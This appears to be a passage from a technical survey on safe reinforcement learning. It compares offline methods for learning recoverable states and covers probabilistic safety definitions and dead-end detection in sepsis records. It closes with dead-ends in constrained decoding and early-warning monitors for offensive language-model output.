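Both methods have to violate constraints many times during training, which is acceptable only in a simulator. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses a fixed set of records, without new trials. This makes taking the minimum over actions risky, because a network can badly underestimate the danger of an action that isn't in the records, and the minimum will then select that action.

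FISOR (Zheng and colleagues, 2024) looks for the best action among the recorded ones. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach and builds on it. Each safe state gets h = −1 and each violation gets h = 25. One network learns the discounted safety value of each recorded action. A second learns a value for the state as a weighted average that favours the safest recorded actions. The policy then imitates recorded actions, favouring those with high reward in states labelled feasible and those with low predicted violation elsewhere.

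With a label of 25, the value k steps before a violation is 26γᵏ − 1. For γ = 0.99, the discount bias then makes the agent mislabel states 325 or more steps before a violation, instead of 69 or more. The larger label also makes false alarms more likely, because the weighted average is never exactly a minimum.

Suppose some recorded actions at a state have a value of −1 and lead to permanent safety, the rest lead to an immediate violation, and the training loss weights errors towards the safer actions nine to one. If violations had the label 1, the network would classify the state as safe when at least 10 per cent of the recorded actions were safe. With the label 25, the threshold is about 74 per cent. A weighting of 99 to one lowers it to 20 per cent, but the average then depends heavily on a few records.

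Keswani and colleagues keep this way of labelling states but change how the policy uses it. Their method, FOCAL, trains the policy to adjust each recorded action slightly, to increase reward in a feasible state or reduce predicted violation in an infeasible one. It ignores recorded actions that appear unsafe in states that appear feasible. On a benchmark of 26 tasks, only FISOR and FOCAL, of the eight methods tested, kept average cost within the limit on every task. FOCAL earned more reward on average than FISOR in two of the three groups of tasks and about the same in the third, where its cost was higher. FOCAL took 1.4 seconds to run 1,000 steps of a walking task, while FISOR took about 18.

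### Building the set layer by layer

Wang and Zhang return to the exact recursion, which starts from the constraint set and repeatedly removes states where no action keeps the system in the remaining set. Their method, Monotone Viability Learning, carries out this recursion with recorded transitions. In each layer, a transition is labelled 1 if it caused no violation and its next state survived the previous layer, and 0 otherwise. A network trained on these labels estimates how often the recorded behaviour gets a 1 at each state, and the state survives if that estimate is at least a threshold, usually 0.1. Because the labels are 0 or 1 in every layer, distant violations aren't discounted.

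If the network mistakenly keeps a doomed state at one layer, a later layer can still remove it. But a recoverable state that the network discards never returns, and states that depend on it may then be discarded too. Wang and Zhang therefore keep a state at layer k, regardless of the network's estimate, if at least k safe transitions follow it in the data. When outcomes are certain, those transitions prove that the agent can stay safe for k steps from that state.

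Their recovery theorem says what the data must contain. Let C be a set of states that satisfy the constraint, and suppose that from every state in C, the recorded behaviour has a probability of at least α of choosing an action that keeps the system in C. Suppose also that the network's estimates are never more than ε₋ too low or ε₊ too high. If outcomes are certain and

ε₊ < threshold ≤ α − ε₋

then every state in C survives all the layers, and every state that survives all the layers is recoverable. With α = 0.2 and errors of at most 0.05, for example, a threshold of 0.1 works. If C can be the whole recoverable set, the method recovers it exactly.

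The coverage condition is hardest to meet at the boundary. At 5.5 m and 10 m/s, the model car can stop in time only with full braking. If the recorded drivers chose braking levels evenly between 0 and 10 m/s², the probability of exactly full braking is zero. Even without estimation errors, a threshold of 0.1 keeps a state only if the hardest tenth of these braking levels, 9 m/s² and above, all succeed. The method therefore learns the set for a car whose maximum braking is 9 m/s², which needs about 6.06 m to stop from 10 m/s. At that speed, the learned set excludes about half a metre of recoverable distances, but it includes no state from which the model car cannot stop in time.

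Wang and Zhang tested the method on a Dubins car near a round obstacle. The car moves at constant speed and can only steer. They used 200,000 recorded transitions and compared the results with a numerical solution at 60,000 states. FVI, the third method in the table, requires known dynamics.

| Method | Unrecoverable states labelled safe | Recoverable states labelled doomed | Training time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
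| Monotone Viability Learning | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 |
| FVI | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 |

FISOR made only cautious errors in this test, but the discount bias alone would cause the opposite kind. The weighted average over recorded actions is a likely cause of the cautious errors. The test was unlikely to reveal the discount bias. A car heading for the centre of the obstacle must start turning about 0.7 units from its edge, and from there even the best steering can delay an unavoidable collision by only about ten steps. The new method's accuracy levelled off after about ten layers, which fits this estimate. A harder test would use a system whose violations become unavoidable hundreds of steps in advance.

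The data also suited the method. Many runs started near the obstacle, and the recorded steering included many commands at the limits, which are the actions most likely to prevent a collision.

To use the result for control, Wang and Zhang train a policy to imitate high-reward, low-cost records and another network to predict whether an action leads to a surviving state. If the policy's action scores at least 0.99, the controller applies it. Otherwise it compares ten candidates and applies the one with the lowest predicted cost. They tested this on 17 simulated robot and car tasks, with three training runs per task and 20 episodes per run.

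| Method | Robots: reward, cost | Driving: reward, cost | Tasks within the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monotone Viability Learning | 0.56, 0.04 | 0.58, 0.03 | 17 |
| GSCO | 0.52, 0.07 | 0.42, 0.15 | 17 |
| FISOR | 0.43, 0.17 | 0.40, 0.38 | 16 |
| LSPC | 0.50, 0.88 | 0.71, 1.09 | 9 |

GSCO and LSPC are two other recent offline methods. A cost of 1 means the policy used its whole allowance of 10 per episode, so even 0.04 is an average cost of 0.4 per episode. Imitation without the learned check earned more reward on the robot tasks but came close to the cost limit. When Wang and Zhang removed the protection for safe records, cost rose and reward fell, as expected if wrongly discarded states distort later labels.

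These scores measure average cost, and Keswani and colleagues say that their own results on this kind of benchmark don't show safety at every step. Small differences between methods in such tables also mean little, because the figures vary between papers. On one driving task with dense traffic, Wang and Zhang report a cost for FISOR that works out at 12.6 per episode, while the figure from Keswani and colleagues works out at about 1.25.

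### When nobody has recorded a violation

An operator often stops a real robot just before it hits something. The last recorded states are then labeled safe, although inertia would soon have carried the robot into the obstacle. If no record contains a violation, every label is −1 and the discounted value is −1 everywhere. An agent that learns from these labels gives a car 5 m from a wall the same value as one 50 m away.

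Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, simulate the missing violations. Their method, PROCO, prompts a large language model with a written description of the constraint to generate a function that marks unsafe states, deliberately including some that are only close to a violation. They check this function against up to 100 unsafe samples and measure how many safe records it marks as unsafe. If either result is unsatisfactory, the language model generates the function again.

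PROCO also trains several models of the dynamics on the safe records. It simulates short runs from recorded states, with some random variation in the actions, and keeps those that reach a marked state. Training the safety value on these runs then extends the warning to earlier states, using the worst prediction among the models. The reward network and the imitation part of training still use only real records.

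Marking states within 1 m of the wall as unsafe shortens the simulation needed to identify unrecoverable states. The model car that starts 5.0 m from the wall at 10 m/s hits it at the eighth step, but comes within 1 m of it after six steps. The models' predictions therefore have less time to diverge from reality. However, the car must now be 6.5 m from the wall instead of 5.5 m to count as recoverable.

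Xue and colleagues removed all violations from the data for 17 simulated tasks and added PROCO to three existing methods. A cost of at most 1 counts as safe.

| Method | Safe tasks, alone | Safe tasks, with PROCO | Cost, alone | Cost, with PROCO | Reward, alone | Reward, with PROCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FISOR | 0 | 15 | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 | 12 | 4.96 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
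| LSPC | 2 | 8 | 6.99 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Plain imitation of the safe records was unsafe on every task, with an average cost of 4.44. A policy that copies safe driving imperfectly will sometimes leave the recorded states, and the records don't show which departures are dangerous.

The loss of reward is large, and some of it may come from unnecessary caution. Xue and colleagues compared PROCO's labels with those of a FISOR network trained on many unsafe records. PROCO almost never labelled a state safe that FISOR labelled unsafe, but it more often labelled a state unsafe that FISOR labelled safe. FISOR's labels are also estimates, so the comparison shows agreement rather than accuracy. PROCO's advantage was greatest when unsafe data were scarce. With all the original violations restored, adding PROCO still lowered cost, but it also lowered reward. Longer simulations made the navigation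 tasks less safe, probably because the dynamics of those tasks are harder to learn.

### What the data must contain

A single long, safe run is good evidence that its starting state is recoverable. If outcomes are certain, it proves that the agent can stay safe from that state for the length of the run. A crash is much weaker evidence that the starting state was doomed, because another action might have prevented it. To establish that a state is doomed, an agent needs evidence about every action, or a reason to believe that the tested action was the best available. For example, a car that hits a wall under full braking was doomed if it could only brake, but a robot that could also swerve might have avoided the wall.

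Records near the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states are far more useful for locating it than records elsewhere. If a car at 10 m/s crashes under full braking from 5.4 m and stops in time from 5.6 m, those two runs locate the boundary to within 20 cm. A thousand runs from 50 m would not narrow that range. Ordinary driving mostly produces records far from the boundary, because competent drivers keep their distance.

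The data must also include the actions that rescue the system. If no recorded driver ever braked harder than 5 m/s², the data alone provide no evidence that a car at 8 m and 10 m/s can stop. An agent with an accurate model can calculate that it can, and one that can run trials may discover it. With a method limited to recorded actions, the agent treats the state as unrecoverable or guesses from similar states.

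The amount of data seems to matter less once these conditions hold. On three tasks, Wang and Zhang trained the safety networks on only a quarter of the records and found little change in reward or cost. (They left the imitation policy and the cost network as they were, so this doesn't show that a quarter of the data is enough for the whole system.)

### Two kinds of error

An agent that labels a doomed state safe may enter it, and by the time the label changes, no action can prevent the violation. If it instead labels a recoverable state doomed, it loses reward because it avoids the state or concentrates on reducing a violation it could have prevented. An agent that wrongly labels a narrow passage doomed may never reach its goal.

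Choosing among actions makes the agent more likely to encounter the first kind of error, in which the network labels a doomed state safe. Suppose every available action leads to a doomed state, and the network labels 1 per cent of such states safe. If the agent compares 16 actions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one action looks safe is about 15 per cent. FOCAL compares actions this way, sampling candidates and taking the highest-reward one that its network labels safe. Errors at nearby states are usually correlated, so the true figure could be much lower, but an error rate measured on random states can still understate the risk.

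The same selection happens during training. A single doomed state with a falsely low value lowers the minimum at the state before it, and further updates can spread this error to earlier states, just as they spread correct warnings. Keswani and colleagues train two safety networks and use the more pessimistic estimate, while PROCO uses the worst prediction from several models. Both methods accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer doomed states.

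An engineer can also adjust the balance between safety and reward by changing the threshold. On one drone task, Wang and Zhang raised the required share of successful actions from 0.005 to 0.2, which reduced cost substantially but also lowered reward. At 0.3 the cost rose again, so beyond some point a stricter threshold excluded useful states without making the drone safer.

### What verification can establish

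For small systems, researchers can compare a learned set with a numerical solution, as Wang and Zhang did for the Dubins car. The comparison shows which states the learned set wrongly includes or omits, but it works only where a grid could have provided the answer without learning. For larger systems, Ganai and colleagues say it is an open challenge to verify that learned values preserve the guarantees of reachability analysis.

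For a safety proof, the learned set must be a controlled invariant subset of the constraint set, but it need not be the largest one. Checking for invariance can reveal the discount bias. With γ = 0.99, the model car's learned set at 10 m/s begins at 5.28 m. One step of full braking from there takes the car to 4.28 m and 9 m/s, but at that speed the set begins at 4.34 m. No action keeps the car in the set, so the set is not controlled invariant.

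An engineer has to make this check for every state in the set, including those between test points. For neural networks, methods that bound the output over whole regions can sometimes do this, as with the learned barrier functions discussed earlier. These methods need a model of the dynamics with known error bounds, and the computation grows quickly with the size of the network and the number of state variables.

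Testing a policy from random starting states gives a weaker result. If the policy has no violations in 3,000 independent runs, its violation rate is below about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This bound applies only to runs of the same length from the same distribution of starting states, and it doesn't rule out a small doomed region that the tests never reached.

The convergence and recovery theorems don't close this gap for a trained network. Wang and Zhang's theorem assumes a bound on the estimation error at every state still in the set, in every layer, but a test on held-out records measures the error only at the states in those records. Their action check has the same limit, because a score of 0.99 from a trained classifier doesn't prove that the next state is recoverable.

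With a reliable model, a controller can use the learned values to propose actions and check each one with model predictive shielding, instead of certifying the whole set. The shielding guarantee doesn't depend on the network's labels.

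## What does doomed mean when outcomes are random?

The definitions so far assume that each action has only one possible result. Suppose instead that every step carries at least a 0.1 per cent chance of a violation, whatever the controller does. The chance of surviving 1,000 steps is then at most 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Over 10,000 steps it is below 0.005 per cent, and over an unlimited time it is zero. No policy can keep the system safe for ever, so every state in the constraint set counts as doomed, whether a car is cruising on an empty road or about to hit a wall.

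### When eventual failure is certain

This argument needs the risk at every step to stay above some fixed positive number. If the risk is instead 0.1 per cent divided by the square of the step number, it is always positive, but the system still has a probability of about 99.8 per cent of surviving for ever.

The risk can also end if the system reaches a state where nothing can go wrong. Suppose the model car's brakes have a 1 per cent chance of doing nothing at each step, but a stopped car stays stopped. At a distance of 5.5 m and a speed of 10 m/s, the brakes must work ten times in a row for the car to stop in time. With more distance, the car can still stop in time if the brakes fail at some steps.

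| Distance at 10 m/s (m) | Chance of stopping in time |
| --- | --- |
| 5.4 | 0% |
| 5.5 | 90.4% |
| 6.5 | 99.7% |
| 7.5 | 99.995% |

No distance makes the chance of stopping in time exactly 100 per cent, because the brakes could fail any number of times. In motion planning, states graded by this chance are called probabilistic collision states.

Eventual failure can be certain even if some steps carry no risk. Suppose the number still doubles at each step and the controller still adds or subtracts up to 1, but a random push, spread evenly between −0.6 and 0.6, is then added. From zero, the number cannot leave the permitted range of −2 to 2 in one step. But if five pushes in a row each move the number at least 0.55 further from zero after the controller has acted, its distance from zero will be at least 0.55, 0.65, 0.85, 1.25 and finally 2.05, whatever the controller does. Each such push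 has a chance of at least one in 24, so the chance of a violation within five steps is at least one in 8 million from any permitted state. The same minimum applies to every further five steps, so a violation is certain eventually. If the pushes never exceeded 0.5 in either direction, the controller could keep a number that started at zero in range forever.

In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove that some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the constraint set contains a robust invariant set, which is a set that the system never leaves once inside, whatever the disturbance. They assume that the constraint set is closed and bounded, the dynamics are continuous, and the disturbances are independent and drawn from a known bounded range, every part of which has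 positive probability. Their system has no control input, so the result applies to a controlled system once its policy is fixed.

For the car, the stopped states form a robust invariant set, and the table gives the chance of reaching it in time. Wu and colleagues' method likewise first computes a robust invariant set, then uses samples of the disturbance to certify states from which the system will probably reach that set without a violation. The method doesn't require the distribution of the disturbance, but it has a small chance, set in advance by the user, of giving a false guarantee because the samples are unrepresentative.

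Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so it can push a system out of any bounded set. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) therefore limits the probability of leaving within K steps. In continuous time, a controller can sometimes keep the system inside by pushing back with a force that grows without limit near the boundary. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (2023) shows that this force must also grow fast enough. If h is the distance to the boundary, a force that grows like 1/√h still lets the system out with positive probability. It has to grow roughly like 1/h, which no real actuator can do.

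### What the weaker requirements promise

Engineers can replace the yes-or-no definition in several ways.

| Requirement | What it promises | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety under every disturbance in a known range | No violation, ever | Disturbances outside the range |
| Safety for N steps with a minimum probability | A known total risk over those steps | Everything after step N |
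| A limit on the risk at each step | No single step is very risky | The total, which grows with time |

If the car's brakes always deliver between 9 and 10 m/s², a distance of 6.06 m at 10 m/s meets the first requirement, but if the brakes can fail completely, no distance is enough. Limiting the chance of a violation to 0.1 per cent per step still allows a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation over 1,000 steps. Keeping that overall chance below 1 per cent would require a limit of about 0.001 per cent per step.

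A limit on the risk at the next step is myopic, like the one-step filter. With working brakes, the car at 5.0 m and 10 m/s meets any such limit until a collision is one step away.

Some definitions only require the system to be in the set with a given probability at each separate time. For example, each of ten runs of ten steps might leave the set for one step, with a different step for each run. At every step, 90 per cent of the runs would be safe, but none would be safe throughout.

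Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019), in *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, use definitions that cover the whole path. To find the best chance of staying in a set for N steps, they work backwards:

V_N(s) = 1 for every state s in the set

Vₖ(s) = the highest expected value of Vₖ₊₁ at the next state that any action achieves

States outside the set have value zero, and V₀(s) is the highest probability of staying inside the set when starting from s. The recursion resembles the one for the recoverable set, but with probabilities instead of yes or no.

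Keeping only the states above some minimum probability doesn't ensure persistent feasibility. Suppose a controller requires a 99 per cent chance of stopping in time. The car at 6.5 m meets this requirement, with a 99.7 per cent chance. If the brakes then fail for one step, the car is at 5.5 m, still moving at 10 m/s, and its chance is only 90.4 per cent. The controller's problem now has no solution, although the calculation of the original 99.7 per cent included the possibility of such a failure.

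Gao and colleagues define a probabilistic controlled invariant set more strictly. From every state in the set, some policy must keep the system in the set for N steps with at least the required probability. To compute such a set, they discard the states that fall short, recalculate the probabilities for the smaller set, and repeat until every remaining state qualifies. The procedure always ends if there are finitely many states and actions. The system can still leave the set by chance, and the guarantee then no longer applies. They also define a version for unlimited time and show that such a set always contains a robust controlled invariant set, in line with the theorem of Wu and colleagues.

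### Avoiding any chance of a violation

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) applies the strictest requirement to an agent that must discover the dangers as it acts. Each episode lasts H steps. Each state has a cost between 0 and 1, which the agent observes with noise, and is unsafe if that cost exceeds a threshold. The violation at each step is the amount by which the cost exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't, so a safe step cannot offset an unsafe one.

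They find the states to avoid by working backwards from the end of the episode:

U_H = the unsafe states

Uₕ = Uₕ₊₁, plus the states where every action has some chance of leading into Uₕ₊₁

Any chance of a violation counts, however small. With 100 steps left, a car at 10 m/s whose brakes can fail is in the avoided set unless it is at least 100 m from the wall, because the brakes might fail 99 times in a row. Xiong and colleagues assume that the starting state is not in U₁, or equivalently that some policy never violates the constraint during an episode. If every action carried a 0.1 per cent risk of violating the constraint, no starting state would satisfy this assumption.

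Their algorithm initially treats every action as safe. It records which states have followed each action, and marks a state as unsafe only when the observed costs are clearly too high. Before each episode it recalculates the sets Uₕ and then maximises reward using only actions that have never led into them.

Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and T the total number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their theorem gives

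regret ≤ √(H²SAT)

total violation ≤ √(ST) + S²AH²

Regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy that never violates the constraint. The paper's abstract gives a slightly weaker regret bound, with H³ in place of H². The term √(ST) comes from the noisy costs. It doubles when T quadruples, so the average violation per step halves. The other term comes from new transitions, in which an action leads to a state that has never followed it before. These can occur at most S²AH times, and each can cause violations in at most one episode of H steps. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least C, S/C replaces √(ST) and the total violation stops growing with T.

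An agent that starts with no knowledge cannot avoid all violations. Xiong and colleagues prove that any algorithm with low enough regret on every problem must have a total violation of order √(ST) on at least one. In their experiments, their algorithm's reward approached that of the best safe policy, while methods that limited only expected cost settled on policies that still had violations.

### Learning a filter for a limited horizon

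Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, use the second requirement because their noise is unbounded. They count a state as viable if some policy keeps the system safe for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, learns a safety filter for such states in four repeated stages:

1. Train seven neural networks to predict the next state. Where their predictions disagree, the model is uncertain.
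2. Train a filter inside this model to avoid both failures and uncertain regions.
3. Train a control policy, using the filter whenever the policy acts in the real environment.
4. Add the new data and start again. As the model becomes certain about more states, the filter can permit more actions.

The filter receives a reward of 1 for each step in a safe and certain region, and a penalty of 1/(1 − γ) for leaving it. With γ = 0.99, leaving after k steps gives a discounted total of 100 × (1 − 2 × 0.99ᵏ). Apart from the scale and the sign, this is the discounted safety value from the previous section, so distant failures count for little here too. In one test, changing γ to 0.98 or 0.995 made no significant difference.

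Eisele and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. In one, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal near the end of its track. In the other, a two-legged walker with 17 state variables had to move forward while keeping its height between 0.8 and 1.2. A single jump can doom the walker, because if it pushes off too hard, nothing it does in the air will keep it below the upper limit.

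On the cart and walker tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than the three methods it was compared with. It had at most one failure per run on the cart task. It earned more reward than the two methods with safety mechanisms on the cart task, and about as much as the better of them on the walker. The third method, which had no safety mechanism, earned more reward than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks.

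These counts exclude the initial data, which Eisele and colleagues collected without safety constraints. The cart task needed 30,000 initial steps and the walker 4 million, compared with 40,000 real steps in each later round of training. The other safe methods had the same number of uncounted steps. On a real robot, most of the falls might happen before the filter exists. Existing logs could replace the initial data, but they would have to cover the possible actions densely. The method also has no proven value of δ, because its safety depends on the accuracy of the learned model and filter.

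### Dead-ends

A dead-end is a state from which a bad outcome is certain, whatever the agent does. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea to help agents explore, because random exploration can take prohibitively long in environments with many dead-ends. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) applied it to hospital records. A patient's stay ends in recovery or death, so the risk doesn't continue forever and not every state is a dead-end.

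The security rule limits how often a policy may choose a risky action. If an action leads to a dead end or immediate failure with probability at least λ, the policy may choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. For example, if the risk is 80 per cent, the policy may choose the action at most 20 per cent of the time.

Nobody can calculate these risks directly without knowing all the dead-ends, so the agent learns a value Q_D instead. It receives −1 for a bad ending and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The best achievable value of an action is then minus the lowest possible probability of a bad ending after it, and the rule holds if

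π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

where π(s, a) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. Suppose an action has a 30 per cent chance of leading to a dead-end, a 10 per cent chance of immediate failure, and a 5 per cent chance of ending badly later despite the best treatment. Then Q_D is −0.45 and the cap is 55 per cent, a little stricter than the 60 per cent that the rule requires. In a dead-end, every action has a value of −1.

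The rule limits how often a policy can choose dangerous actions, but does not forbid them. If one action is harmless and another has a 90 per cent risk, a policy may choose the dangerous one 10 per cent of the time, for a total risk of 9 per cent. The rule can also be impossible to obey. If there are only three actions and each has an 80 per cent risk, each is capped at 20 per cent. The caps then add up to only 60 per cent, but a policy's action probabilities must add up to 100 per cent.

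### The sepsis study

Fatemi and colleagues trained their method on intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database, and covered 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died. The records contained 44 measurements in four-hour steps and 25 treatment choices, which combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

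One network summarised each patient's history as a state. A second estimated Q_D, and a third estimated Q_R, the corresponding value for recovery. The method raised a red flag for a state when, across the 25 treatments, the median Q_D fell below −0.25 and the median Q_R fell below 0.75. These thresholds were chosen to separate survivors from non-survivors.

In tests on patients excluded from the training data, the method flagged more than 12 per cent of the treatments given to non-survivors 24 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.6 per cent. It identified 2.7 per cent of non-survivors as having entered a dead-end up to 48 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.2 per cent. Red flags lasted more than eight hours for 32.6 per cent of non-survivors and 0.5 per cent of survivors.

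These results show that the flags are related to mortality, but not that the flagged states were dead-ends. If the 48-hour rates apply to the whole test group of 282 non-survivors and 2,660 survivors, the method flagged about eight patients who died and five who lived, but nobody survives a true dead-end. The thresholds are also far from the theoretical value of −1. Because the method uses the median, it can flag a state in which 12 of the 25 treatments look promising. Fatemi and colleagues chose the median to limit the effect of extreme estimation errors, and they warn doctors not to read a red flag as a mathematical dead-end.

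Fatemi and colleagues also compared 74 non-survivors with 77 survivors around the time of each patient's first flag. The two groups' estimates were similar before the flag and diverged after it, and the estimates suggested that better treatments had been available. They did not test the method at another hospital or ask clinicians to review its advice.

The original method had a weaker result in a later study by an overlapping team. In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) used data on 6,188 sepsis patients, 836 of whom died, from MIMIC-IV, a newer release of the database. They measured how well each method separated patients who died from survivors, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The original method scored 0.66.

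Killian and colleagues' new version scored 0.79. It estimates the whole distribution of outcomes for each treatment and judges the treatment by the average of the worst cases. It also penalises high estimates for treatments that the data don't support. Either change alone brought the score to about 0.77. The new version raised warnings about ten hours earlier on average, but for survivors as well as non-survivors. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about the treatments.

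### When a dead-end is only in the records

A state can look like a dead-end because the records lack the treatment that would have worked, such as a higher dose, just as the car's recorded drivers never braked hard. Random outcomes also make it harder to rule out a treatment that doctors did try, because one that saves 5 per cent of patients has a 13 per cent chance of saving none of the first 40.

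Doctors also choose treatments for reasons that the records may not contain. Suppose two groups of patients look identical in the data, but doctors can see that one is sicker. They give the sicker group a strong drug, and 80 per cent die, although all would have died without it. The other group doesn't get the drug, and 10 per cent die. In the records, patients who received the drug die eight times as often, so a method that compares outcomes may flag a treatment that saved a fifth of those who received it.

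Decisions to stop treatment can make a prediction of death come true. Fatemi and colleagues define death as the last record of a non-survivor when death is imminent, which can include when staff disconnect life support or a patient asks for treatment to end. If doctors usually withdraw care from patients in a certain state, nearly all the records from that state end in death, even for patients whom further treatment might have saved. Fatemi and colleagues cite clinical notes about a move to comfort care as confirmation that dead-ends exist, but these notes are weaker evidence than that, because they show only that the doctors had lost hope.

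To estimate the effect of a treatment from such data, researchers have to assume that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and that similar patients received different treatments. *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death* (2025) defends these assumptions for its analysis of MIMIC-III by including all the available measurements thought to be relevant and finding that the treatment groups overlap substantially in their recorded characteristics. Checking for overlap cannot detect an unrecorded cause, and it gives no information about a treatment that no doctor tried.

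## Do language models and software agents face the same problem?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token. The dynamics are simpler than a car's, because the next state is the old text plus one token. A software agent is a language model that can also call tools, such as a file system or a payment service. Its actions are tool calls, and its state includes the history of the task and whatever the tools can change. The constraint is a judgement about the text or the effects of the calls.

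*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines safety for such agents as control engineers do, so a safe state is a recoverable one.

Stopping is harder to carry over from robots to language models. LaValle's definition does not let a robot escape a collision by ending its plan early, but a language model can end its text, refuse a request or hand the task to a person. If stopping is always safe, no state that satisfies the constraint is doomed, just as a car at rest is safe at any distance from the wall.

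### A prefix with no valid ending

Stopping does not help when the output has to be complete, as with computer code or a data file. Constrained decoding is the usual way to make a model produce such output. At each step, a mask rules out every token that cannot legally continue the text.

Suppose a model must output balanced brackets in at most ten characters. After five opening brackets, it has five characters left and needs all of them to close the brackets. An ordinary mask still allows a sixth opening bracket, because brackets may be nested to any depth, but the model then has six brackets to close and only four characters left. The open brackets correspond to the car's stopping distance, and the remaining characters to its distance from the wall.

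Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, calls a state dead if no ending can complete it, and b-viable if it can be completed within b more tokens. Grammar masks usually ensure that a valid ending exists, but not that it fits within the token limit. Without a limit, a model may never finish. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that models sometimes repeat valid text endlessly, and that smaller models do so more often.

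In Zhang's remedy, the decoder always stores one checked completion that fits within the limit. When the model generates a different token, the decoder searches for a completion that starts with that token, and accepts the token only if it finds one. Otherwise it writes the next token of the stored completion.

In the main test, a small Qwen model translated 1,132 English sentences into formal representations of their meaning. The 68-token limit was long enough for about 90 per cent of the reference answers, and the 78-token limit for about 95 per cent. The scores, out of 100, measure agreement with those answers.

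| Method | 68 tokens: valid, score | 78 tokens: valid, score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mask only | 93.5%, 86.27 | 96.8%, 89.28 |
| New search at every step, nothing stored | 99.9%, 91.26 | 99.8%, 91.61 |
| Mask, then go back and repair | 100%, 91.27 | 100%, 91.69 |
| Stored completion | 100%, 91.33 | 100%, 91.72 |

Going back works almost as well because a decoder, unlike a car, can undo its steps by deleting tokens that nobody has read yet (up to 27 in this test). The stored completion made a larger difference when Zhang deliberately withheld three quarters of the new completions. The method with a stored completion finished all 1,132 sentences, while the method with nothing stored finished only 344.

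*Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) derives the least restrictive mask that guarantees a valid output within a token limit. On the formats tested, this mask changed nothing until the last 17 to 38 tokens. If no valid output fits, the decoder can report this before it starts.

Diffusion language models can reach a dead end because they fill in positions in any order and may leave a gap that is too short. *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a C program with a single empty position between the brackets of a "for" statement. The statement needs at least two semicolons there, which usually take two tokens. An earlier method accepts this text because it treats every gap as able to hold any number of tokens.

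Their method, LAVE, fills the gaps several times with tokens that the model considers likely. It accepts a new token only if a parser finds that at least one filled version can still become a valid program. With ten fillings, it recognised 98.1 and 97.3 per cent of the completable texts for the two models tested. The remaining errors are cautious ones, and LAVE has a recovery step for models that get stuck after repeated rejections. (Its definition of a completable text ignores the maximum length, so it would not rule out the sixth bracket.)

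Even when a valid ending exists, a mask can lead a model towards an ending it would rarely choose. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), the output must be a five-digit binary string, and a string that starts with 0 may continue only with 0s. Of the 17 valid strings, 16 start with 1. If a model picks digits at random and we keep only the valid strings, one in 17 starts with 0. With a mask, half do, because both first digits are legal. To correct this, the decoder would have to weight each token by the probability that the model will then finish with a valid string, which is intractable to compute exactly. *AdapTrack* (2025) instead lets the decoder go back and reconsider an earlier token.

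### Is offensive text ever unavoidable?

Almost any opening of a text allows an acceptable ending. For example, a sentence that begins with a threat can turn out to be a quotation in a news report about an arrest. Cao and colleagues therefore used a weaker notion of a dead-end in 2023. *Successor Features for Efficient Multisubject Controlled Text Generation* (2023) describes a β-dead-end as a state from which an undesired ending follows with probability at least β. Their method lowers the probability of tokens that lead to such states.

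GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 83.2 per cent of toxic prompts. The new method reduced this to 18.5 per cent, compared with 32.2 per cent for a filter that generated up to four complete continuations and rejected toxic ones.

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) looks for early warnings inside a language model. Each layer represents a token as a long list of numbers, and the paper uses the list from layer 20 as the state. A classifier trained on tweets labels the text as offensive or not, and another network learns the discounted safety value from recorded responses. On average, the warning came 7 to 10 tokens before the offensive text.

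For Llama2-7b, the monitor flagged 98.5 per cent of offensive responses, but also 25 per cent of inoffensive ones. Of the two earlier methods in the comparison, SAP flagged almost everything and RE-Control almost nothing. The new monitor is clearly better, but if 14 per cent of responses are offensive, as they were for this model on one test set, about 60 per cent of its alarms would be false.

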